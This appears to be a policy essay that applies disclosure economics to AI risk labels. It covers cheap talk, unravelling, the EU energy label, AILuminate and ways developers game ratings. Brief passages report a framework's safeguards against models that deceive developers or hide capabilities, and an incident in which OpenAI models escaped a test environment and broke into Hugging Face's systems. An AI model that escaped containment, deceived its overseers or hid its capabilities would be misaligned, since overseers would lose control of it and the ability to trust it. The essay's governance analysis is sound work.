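A developer at 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Developers below 0.3 prefer the first label and those above it prefer the second, so nobody has a reason to lie. But the second, more flattering label covers 70% of the range.

The more developers want to exaggerate, the fewer usable classes there can be. The formula in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives up to five classes if developers want to exaggerate by 0.02, two at 0.1, and only one, which is useless, at 0.25 or more. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such classes exist, but confirmed the result.

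Cheap talk can be more informative about rank. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. Each product, like the option of buying nothing, is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer. If the seller stays silent, the buyer expects 1/2 from either product and buys half the time. If the seller points out the better one, the buyer expects 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller earns the same from either product, so it has no reason to lie about which is better.

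This may help explain why tier names usually rank the models in one release correctly. OpenAI gains if customers can find the model that suits them, though it has some reason to favour Sol, which costs more. It gains nothing similar from being candid about how dangerous the whole range is.

A risk level can create obligations for the developer that assigns it. OpenAI has to add safeguards to a model it rates High, so readers have more reason to believe that rating than a name like "mini". The same requirement gives OpenAI a reason to rate a borderline model lower.

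### Disclosure without compulsion

Two papers from 1981 considered what happens when buyers can verify a seller's claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because buyers will eventually count the apples. Buyers can infer that a seller who promises "at least six" has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Even a monopolist who will never meet these customers again therefore does best by giving the exact number.

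Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of evidence about a product. Buyers suspect that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he reports everything that matters to their decision.

With several developers, disclosure can spread from the safest to the most dangerous. Suppose four AI developers have models with risks of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the most dangerous. Each can publish a result that anyone can verify, and buyers assume that any model without a published result has the average risk of all such models.

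| Still silent | Buyers' estimate of their risk | Who discloses next |
|---|---:|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | The developer at 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | The developer at 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 | The developer at 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody has to |

The safest developer discloses its risk so that buyers don't assume it is the average, 2.5. Buyers then assume a higher average for the rest, so the next safest discloses too. Once three developers have disclosed, buyers can infer the fourth's risk. Economists call this unravelling. It needs a law against lying but no law that requires disclosure.

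Grossman also considered qualities that are too hard to describe or verify. A car buyer can't inspect the quality of construction but can tell when the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. An AI developer could promise to pay for certain kinds of damage. That might work for leaked customer data, but the promise would be much less credible for a biological attack, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used.

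### Where the process stops

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research on such disclosure and listed eight conditions behind the basic result. Frontier AI fails several of them:

| Condition | Does it hold for AI models? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one well-defined dimension | No. A model can be good at hacking and poor at biology |
| Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers don't | Partly. OpenAI often can't rule a danger in or out |
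| Disclosure is free | No. Good tests are expensive |
| Sellers don't react strategically to each other | No. A few large rivals watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Often not, when the improvement protects other people |
| Buyers want the same things | No. Security researchers may want fewer safeguards |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful |
| Buyers know the range of quality on the market | Only roughly |

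The fifth condition matters most for severe risks. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets gains almost nothing personally from a lower chance that a stranger uses it to make a weapon, so that customer may not punish a developer that discloses nothing. Regulators, insurers and large companies have better reasons to do so, which is a reason to design the label for them first.

Small changes to the four-developer example are enough to stop the process early:

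| Change | Who discloses | Estimate for the silent |
|---|---|---:|
| Disclosure costs as much as 0.8 points of risk | 1 and 2 | 3.5 |
| Buyers always assume that a silent developer is a 2.5 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 |
| Each developer has a 50% chance of having no conclusive results | 1 and 2, if they have results | 2.8 |

In the first case, the developer at 3 could improve its reputation by only half a point, which isn't worth the cost. In the second, naive buyers assume the two most dangerous models are average. In the third, which is the most relevant to AI, a silent developer may have bad results or no results, so buyers can't tell which. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a seller will always withhold some information in this situation.

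Critics of GPT-5.4 Pro couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested the model privately. A rule requiring developers to list the tests they ran, including those with confidential results, could reduce this uncertainty with little extra work.

A developer can also hide bad news in a long report. Milgrom modelled a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, so the seller reports the most favourable pieces. In the same way, a developer with 20 test results would show the best three if readers could absorb only three. Milgrom's buyers aren't fooled, because they assume the missing results are no better than the worst one shown, but real readers may be less careful. If a rule fixes the fields in advance, the developer can't choose which three results readers see.

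### Evidence from other markets

Dranove and Jin found that unravelling often fails in practice. Before a US law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing didn't disclose the fat content. Dressings without this information varied widely in fat, so buyers could not tell from a missing figure which were the fattiest. When the law forced disclosure, the fattiest dressings lost significant sales. Among American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, only about half volunteered their quality data, and some of those told the certifier not to publish their results.

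Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers trusted silence too much, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. The public is unlikely to get such feedback about the most dangerous models, because disasters are rare.

Mandatory labels have sometimes improved safety. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and hospitalisations from food-borne disease fell by 20%. According to research reviewed by Dranove and Jin, this was mostly because restaurants and people cooking at home improved their hygiene, and less because diners switched to cleaner restaurants. In Massachusetts, large water suppliers that had to mail reports to their customers reduced violations by 30% to 44%.

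A label can change what sellers do even if it changes few buyers' minds, because sellers expect someone to read it. After Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, for example, researchers' objections led the company to change the design.

Mandatory disclosure can also discourage testing. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies. An AI developer that must publish every dangerous result could likewise avoid the tests most likely to produce one. A disclosure rule for AI therefore also needs to require a minimum set of tests.

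Labels based on actual harm are hard to produce when harm is rare. When Medicare, the US public health insurer, compared hospitals' death rates, it could identify only 3% of hospitals as clearly better or worse than the rest. Catastrophic misuse of AI is far rarer than death in hospital, so a label for it has to be based on tests.

### The EU energy label

The European Union introduced a scale from A to G for household appliances in the 1990s. Manufacturers improved their products until the top class filled up, so the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it. By 2017, more than 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold in the EU were in one of the three new classes. Minimum standards had meanwhile removed new fridges below A+ from the market, so a shopper could reasonably have thought an A+ fridge was excellent when it was in the lowest class still sold.

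In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G scale on energy labels for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. A fridge that had been A+++ might now be a C, though it used the same amount of electricity. The 2017 regulation behind the change requires new scales to start with class A empty. It also provides for another reset once 30% of the units sold are in A, or half are in A and B.

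OpenAI's High category has filled up in much the same way, and the EU's experience supports deciding in advance when to change a scale. But it would be dangerous for AI regulators to copy the EU's solution exactly. Moving the boundaries makes sense for fridges because shoppers use the energy label to compare the ones on sale now. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when every model has it, so a scale for dangerous capabilities should add new levels at the top and keep the meaning of the old ones.

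### AILuminate

In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for the computing industry, launched AILuminate, which grades AI systems on how they respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, privacy and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The official test uses about 12,000 confidential prompts. Specialised AI models assess whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The grade depends on the share of answers that break them, usually compared with the share for a reference system made from two of the safer small open-weight models.

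Suppose the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, or 240 out of 12,000. The grades then work out like this:

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | Up to 3 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
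| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

No system got Excellent at launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good and GPT-4o got Good.

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference. If MLCommons adopted a better reference with 120 bad answers, an unchanged system with 300 would drop from Good to Fair. Updating the reference helps keep the middle grades from filling up, but it makes a grade hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version.

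The overall grade also counts bad answers without weighing how bad they are, so twelve useful answers about nerve agents count the same as twelve pieces of careless financial advice. And because the test measures what a system will say, a weak model that gives a useless recipe for a weapon gets a bad mark, while a highly capable model with good refusals gets a good one. A company can use AILuminate to see which chatbot is less likely to embarrass it in front of customers, but the grade can't show what someone could do with stolen weights or after a long attempt to get past the safeguards.

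### Grading the checking

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how thoroughly outsiders have checked a developer's claims. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

An assurance level can't replace a risk level, because an auditor could verify very thoroughly that a model is dangerous, but the two are useful together. "Below High, AAL-1" would mean that a short audit supports the developer's claim that the model is below the threshold, while "Below High, AAL-4" would mean that much stronger evidence supports the same claim. Neither OpenAI's levels nor AILuminate's grades show how strong the evidence is.

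A high assurance level could also falsely reassure readers who mistook it for a safety grade. In an extreme case that Dranove and Jin describe, TRUSTe certified websites as trustworthy without checking them properly, and certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. An assurance level should therefore never appear without the risk finding it supports.

### What a useful label would contain

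A useful label would need at least eight fields:

1. **Snapshot:** the exact version of the model, ideally with a content hash.
2. **Capability level:** a separate level for each domain, such as hacking and biology.
3. **Active safeguards:** what protects this product, with a version number or date.
4. **Access tier:** who can use it.
5. **Residual risk:** how much danger remains with those safeguards and users.
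6. **Tester:** who ran the tests, and who paid for them.
7. **Date:** when the tests took place.
8. **Elicitation:** how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's capabilities, for example how long they worked and whether they turned the safeguards off.

Readers are most likely to overlook the elicitation field. A result of "no working attack found" could follow an afternoon or six months of testing. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more hacking challenges when it had more time, so a score is incomplete unless the time limit is reported with it.

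Wolitzky's lecture suggests one reason to name more than one tester. Two informed parties may both tell the truth if whoever they report to can respond to any disagreement in a way that neither wants. For instance, a regulator could delay a release and make both parties pay for new tests whenever a developer and an outside laboratory disagree. But outside testers often have less access than the developer and may honestly reach different results, so the regulator would need to find out why the results differ before punishing anyone.

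### The label for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

These two products are a good test because they share weights but differ in safeguards. The table covers only hacking, and a full label would repeat the relevant rows for biology and other domains. "Blank" marks an entry with no known public value.

| Field | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Same weights as Mythos 5.1; hash blank | Same weights as Fable 5.1; hash blank |
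| Capability, safeguards off | Same as Mythos 5.1 | 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test; 11.8 of 16 steps on ExploitBench |
| Active safeguards | Strict classifiers, with Opus 4.8 as fallback; version blank | Looser, depending on the user; version blank |
| Access tier | Public | Vetted people and organisations; current number blank |
| Residual risk | Rating blank; Anthropic claims no more help to attackers than from Opus 4.8 | Blank |
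| Testers | Anthropic, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan | Anthropic |
| Date of tests | Exact dates blank; release on 1 September 2026 | Exact dates blank; release on 1 September 2026 |
| Elicitation | Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; 10a Labs: over 6,700 prompts | Safeguards off; total time blank |

Even with the blanks, this label would prevent the main mistake the two names encourage, because its second row shows that Fable has the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos.

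The residual risk row has the least information, though most people would want to read it first. Ideally it would give a probability of disaster, but nobody can calculate that reliably. Developers could more realistically report how much skilled work it takes to get past the safeguards. For Mythos, Anthropic could usefully report how many people have access without the hacking safeguards and how it monitors them.

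Attackers could use some of this information. If a label reported that "the biology classifier misses 8% of requests in Portuguese", they would know to try Portuguese first. The capability fields are less of a problem, since developers already publish most of those scores to attract customers. As a sensible compromise, developers could publish which domains have safeguards, when the safeguards last changed and how much testing they withstood, and give the failure rates and methods only to regulators. A developer could abuse this confidentiality to hide embarrassing results, so the public label should state that a confidential entry exists.

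### One grade or separate fields

People often ignore detailed information. In research that Dranove and Jin review, General Motors employees who were given ratings of health plans responded to the overall ratings and not to the specific measures. Changes in hospital rankings also affected where patients went, even after researchers accounted for the more detailed scores behind them. On this evidence, most people would ignore a table with eight rows.

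An overall grade can hide a severe danger in one area. Suppose regulators score models from 1 to 10 for danger in hacking, biology and acting autonomously. A model with scores of 4, 4 and 4 has the same average as one with 1, 10 and 1, although the second might be able to help cause a pandemic. Using the highest score instead would give them different grades, 4 and 10, but it would also give a model with one extreme danger the same grade as a model with three.

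Combining capability and safeguards in one grade is worse, because Fable and Mythos might get quite different grades and readers would no longer see that the two share the same weights. A new jailbreak could also make the grade wrong overnight, even though the capability level would still be right.

Some buyers consider what affects a simple number. Fertility clinics with many young patients have higher birth rates because those patients are easier to treat. After report cards made the rates public, these clinics had lower market shares, which suggests that people choosing a clinic took patients' ages into account. They had an unusually strong reason to pay attention, as regulators and insurers of AI do.

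A short summary that links to all the fields would probably work best. It could give the highest capability level, the access tier and the assurance level, for example "Critical in hacking; vetted users only; AAL-1". It would take a few seconds to read and would keep capability, access and assurance separate.

### A name suffix or a public register

A rule could put the summary in the model's name, so that nobody would need to look it up. With a mandatory suffix such as `-critical`, programmers would see the level every time they typed the name, and news reports would probably repeat it.

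A suffix works best for information that doesn't change. Capability comes closest to that because the weights of a snapshot are fixed, though new tests can still change the rating. If further laboratory studies changed GPT-5.6's precautionary High rating in biology, OpenAI would have to rename all three models. A suffix for safeguards would be much worse. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice in a month, and renaming the model each time could have broken the software of every customer who used the old name. If Anthropic kept the old name working as an alias, those customers would never see the new suffix.

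A public register avoids this by keeping the name stable and updating the entry. A dated history would also show which safeguards were active at the time of an incident. The developer's API could include a link to the entry with every answer, and people using another company's app would see the link too if that company displayed it.

The obvious weakness is that few people would look. The EU's energy label offers a partial solution. It combines a large letter with a QR code that links to a public database, where manufacturers must register each model before they sell it. The database also has a section that only the authorities can see, and a similar section could hold details about AI models that would help attackers. For AI, the short summary would replace the letter and appear wherever a customer chooses a model. I would leave it out of the model's name, because even a small correction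 there could break programs that use the name.

Registration would cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. Dranove and Jin cite a theoretical result that if expense is the only reason sellers don't disclose, forcing them to do so wastes money. A start-up that adapts an existing open-weight model for customer service shouldn't have to pay for months of tests on biological weapons. It could link to the original model's entry, report only what it changed, and run new tests if it removed safeguards or added a dangerous capability.

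Small developers could also gain more from a trusted label than large ones do. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015) studied eBay UK's "top rated seller" badge in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*. The badge increased demand most when the seller had a short track record, when the market was crowded and when few other sellers had it. A good independent test result might similarly help an unknown AI company, if the company could afford the test. Public funding for the first assessment would cost little compared with the largest developers' budgets, and it would make a blank entry harder to excuse.

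## How developers could game labelling rules, and what would limit it

A developer that wants a lower rating in a public register could lie, but it is often easier to adjust the model, the test or its reading of the rules until the lower rating is technically correct. Some of these tactics have already appeared in AI. For others, the evidence comes from products such as cars and cigarettes, and some are only plausible predictions.

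| Strategy | What the developer gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a threshold | Avoids the duties above it | Seen in cars and farming; predicted for AI |
| Splitting or renaming a model | Keeps each part under a threshold, or escapes a rule that mentions the old name | Renaming seen in cigarettes; both predicted for AI |
| Calling a release a preview | Releases now and reports later | Seen in AI, but the motive is unproven |
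| Testing weakly | Gets a lower rating and needs fewer safeguards | Thin test reports seen in AI, but the motive is unproven |
| Submitting a special variant | Gets a better score than the real product would | Seen in AI, on a chatbot leaderboard |
| Reading a level's duties narrowly | Avoids some of the safeguards | Alleged in AI, and disputed |
| Overstating danger | Advertises a powerful model | Predicted |

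### Staying just under a threshold

California requires a public report for a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations but not for one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶, though the two might be almost identical. A developer could therefore avoid the report by staying just under the threshold. Economists look for this kind of avoidance by checking for bunching, where products cluster on the favourable side of a threshold.

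Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found this kind of gaming in Japanese cars. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of the two standards they studied, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. A manufacturer could therefore get an easier target by adding a little weight.

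The 2014 working paper version of the study explains how to detect this:

1. Count the versions of cars on sale in each 10 kg band of weight.
2. Leave out the bands at the steps and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many versions each band would contain if the steps didn't exist.
3. Compare the real count at each step with the curve.
4. Raise the curve below each step, because the extra cars must have come from there, and repeat until the totals match.

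The curve predicts about 104 versions at 1,520 kg for 2001 to 2008, but there were about 389. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

When Japan introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, the clusters of cars moved to the new steps. Cars might also cluster at certain weights for ordinary engineering reasons, but this shift is hard to explain except as a response to the rule.

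The method can reveal a pattern in car weights without identifying which manufacturers caused it. About 104 of the 389 car versions at 1,520 kg would probably have weighed that much without the rule, so a car's weight alone doesn't show that its manufacturer was gaming the rule.

The extra weight also did harm, because heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that it causes about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. An AI developer that kept its training compute low to avoid having to report might likewise put more effort into methods that the threshold doesn't count, such as letting the model reason for longer when it answers. The rule would then change how developers build dangerous models without making the models safer.

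In AI, bunching would appear as a cluster of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and a gap just above. It would be much harder to detect than in cars, for three reasons.

- **There are few models.** Suppose the curve predicts two models just below the threshold and there are four. Chance alone would produce four or more about 14% of the time.
- **The measurements are poor.** Ito and Sallee knew each car's weight to within 10 kg, usually less than 1%. If outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two, a model at 0.95 × 10²⁶ could appear anywhere from about 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁶, and the cluster would blur away.
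- **The relevant models may be missing.** California requires reports only above its threshold, so a developer that stays just below it doesn't have to tell anyone.

A regulator could fix the last two problems by collecting exact compute figures from developers well below the threshold. If the European Commission moves its threshold, researchers could also check whether a cluster moves with it.

Thresholds don't always cause bunching. Ito and Sallee cite research that found livestock farms stayed small to avoid stricter US rules, and suggestive evidence that companies did the same to avoid securities rules. But a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms in polluted counties, found that firms moved to other counties, with no sign that they changed their size. A leading AI laboratory might likewise decide that a weaker flagship would cost it more than a safety report. Bunching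 seems more likely among second-tier models, which have less to lose from a slightly smaller training run.

### Splitting, renaming and previews

A developer could also divide one product into several models. Suppose it trains a hacking specialist and a biology specialist from scratch, with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each, and sells them together behind a router like the one in GPT-5. Training took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but each model is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate either model as posing systemic risk. Splitting also wastes compute, because each model has to learn language and general knowledge separately, so it would make sense only if complying with the duties were very expensive.

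Renaming a product takes little effort. When a US law banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" from cigarette packets in 2010, manufacturers switched to colours such as gold and silver, and smokers could still find the same products. Renaming would also let an AI developer avoid a rule that refers to models by name, such as "Sol-tier models". It would not help under the EU guidelines, which identify a model by its pre-training run.

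Developers can delay disclosure by labelling a release a preview. Google made its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model card. If a model leads the market for only two months, that delay covers about a third of its lead. Google may have sincerely regarded the release as an experiment. SB 53 now closes most of this loophole for models above its compute threshold.

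### Weak tests and low-tar cigarettes

A test result can be accurate but a poor guide to real use. From the late 1960s, the US Federal Trade Commission's method for measuring tar used a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers made tiny holes in the filters, which mixed air into the smoke and lowered the machine's reading. Smokers often covered the holes with fingers or lips and took bigger, more frequent puffs to get enough nicotine, so they inhaled far more tar than the machine measured. In 2001, a review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the change in cigarette design had benefited public health.

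The smoking machine's readings were accurate, but people didn't smoke the way it did. An AI developer could create a similar mismatch, by accident or on purpose, by testing a model for ten minutes without tools when a real attacker would have weeks and a full set of hacking software.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared how seven developers reported their tests of dangerous capabilities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described the tools they gave their models and said they had tested versions without the usual refusals. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests. None of the seven reported giving a model extra training on a dangerous task, as an attacker with the weights could. The comparison is more than a year old, and a gap in a report doesn't prove that a developer tested weakly on purpose.

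Developers can easily adjust the number of attempts a model gets. According to the institute, Anthropic reported results on hacking puzzles with 30 attempts and OpenAI with 12, while OpenAI often allowed only one attempt on tests of AI self-improvement. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts and a 46% chance in 12. All three figures are accurate, but only the single-attempt figure would fall below a threshold of 10%.

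OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) suggests how little a developer might need to change to avoid a higher risk rating. OpenAI uses three hacking tests as warning signs, and a model has to pass all of them before OpenAI considers rating it High. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. On that test, which gave each model three attempts at each of 34 web-application challenges, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI gave the newer model the higher level, so this is not a case of gaming. But another developer in the same position could have avoided High by testing with slightly worse prompts or a shorter time limit.

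### The Llama 4 variant

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their positions in the resulting ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model ranked second.

Meta took second place on LMArena with `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, not the standard version that people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version as giving longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd. The drop of 30 places makes the difference look larger than it was, because many models had nearly the same score.

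Meta had some defence, since LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, also denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also said it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion (quoted in Willison, 2025).

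Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

This case shows that a developer can get a flattering result if the tester accepts whatever model it is given. It doesn't show that anyone has cheated on a safety test, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. On a safety test, a developer might supply a variant that refuses more requests or is worse at hacking than the model on sale.

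A developer can also submit many variants and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate ranking for image tasks.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the models are identical, because every score includes some luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of one model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

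Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. It calculates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this disappears as new votes arrive. It also says that any provider can test privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where most of the study's authors work.

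The objection about noise doesn't refute the main argument, because a developer that keeps only its best score is exploiting that noise. But LMArena has good reason to dispute the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes in the ranking and LMArena runs it.

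A developer could do the same with a safety test by choosing the variant with the lowest danger score. New votes would eventually correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena, but developers usually test for dangerous capabilities once, before release.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can accept a high rating and then argue about what the rating requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

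*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework when it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework calls for safeguards in case a model with High hacking ability deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

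OpenAI's system card supports both sides. It states OpenAI's interpretation openly, and it reports that OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months and had seen signs that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. But the card also calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepts that people could read it as the Midas Project did. It also says the monitoring would not be adequate for a full Safeguards Report on internal use, because it doesn't prevent harm as it happens.

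OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, and relied on related tests such as TerminalBench. It reports in the same card that a US government testing centre found the model was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This is a reason to be less confident than OpenAI, though it doesn't prove long-range autonomy, because government experts were directing the work.

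OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It rated the model High in hacking because it couldn't rule High out. It then decided the extra safeguards were unnecessary because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, although it couldn't reliably rule that out either. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the rules did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, but its claim remains an allegation. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and a court might not punish a company for choosing one of two possible readings.

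The argument resumed in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026). Because the incident didn't involve GPT-5.3-Codex, it can't show what that model could do in February.

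Johnston and others also thought that OpenAI's own definition of Critical probably applied. If it did, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston noticed that OpenAI might be able to avoid this requirement, because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have used the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. A few words that OpenAI wrote itself could therefore decide whether it had to stop work. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition, but promised a technical report.

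### Danger as an advertisement

A high risk level can also attract customers, because a model that is good at breaking into software is probably good at writing it. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) mentioned both GPT-5.3-Codex's coding skill and its cybersecurity risks in its headline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model's High risk rating himself.

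A sceptic could call the precautionary rating an exaggeration, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI overstated the danger.

The rating also had drawbacks for OpenAI. People who often used the model for advanced security work had to verify their identity, and some harmless requests set off the filters. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the answers that OpenAI's monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. A developer that wanted only publicity would do better to call its model frighteningly powerful without assigning it a level. Developers would have more reason to exaggerate ratings if the levels carried no duties.

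### When misreporting pays

Gary Becker's economic theory of crime gives a simple way to think about deliberate misreporting. A company that cares only about money will misreport when

G > p × F

where G is what it gains, p is the chance that someone detects the misreporting, and F is the fine. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is at most €60 million.

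| Case | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million |
| EU, turnover of €300 million | €15 million | €1.5 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million |

The gain could easily be larger. Suppose honest testing would delay a new model by two weeks, and the model would bring in a tenth of the large company's revenue. Two weeks of those sales are worth about €77 million, more than the expected fine. Honest testing would be the better choice only if the chance of detection were above 13%. In California, a fine for a single violation wouldn't deter this company even if detection were certain.

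This calculation probably exaggerates the temptation. Some customers would buy two weeks later, and revenue is not profit. A company caught lying could also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the model. Anthropic lost nearly 19 days of Fable 5 sales when the US government shut the model down, and a similar shutdown would cost the company in the example about €104 million on top of the fine. On the other hand, regulators often fine companies much less than the maximum.

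A company that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught but may still profit. If it misreports five times, with a 10% chance of detection each time, it has a 41% chance of being caught at least once. Its expected gain is also five times as large, so the balance between gain and fine stays the same unless regulators re-examine its earlier reports after the first discovery.

### Remedies and their costs

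Regulators could give every model in a family the rating of its most capable member, unless the developer proves that a smaller one deserves a lower rating. This would discourage weak testing of the cheaper tiers, and it would have rated GPT-5.6 correctly, since all three of its tiers were High. Regulators would need to use the family's best result in each area, because Terra beat Sol at some AI research tasks.

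A rule covering a whole model family would burden harmless small models. An email-sorting tool might inherit identity checks that make sense only for a capable hacking model in the same family. Developers could also avoid the rule by giving their flagship a separate family name, so regulators would have to define a family by shared weights or training data rather than by name.

Undisclosed tests are harder to train a model for. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such training by increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to its live ranking. The result may still be relevant to safety tests, which are often fixed sets of questions too.

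Secret test questions may not stay secret. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt sent during testing. To keep the questions secret, testers would have to replace them regularly or run the model on computers the developer can't monitor. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test.

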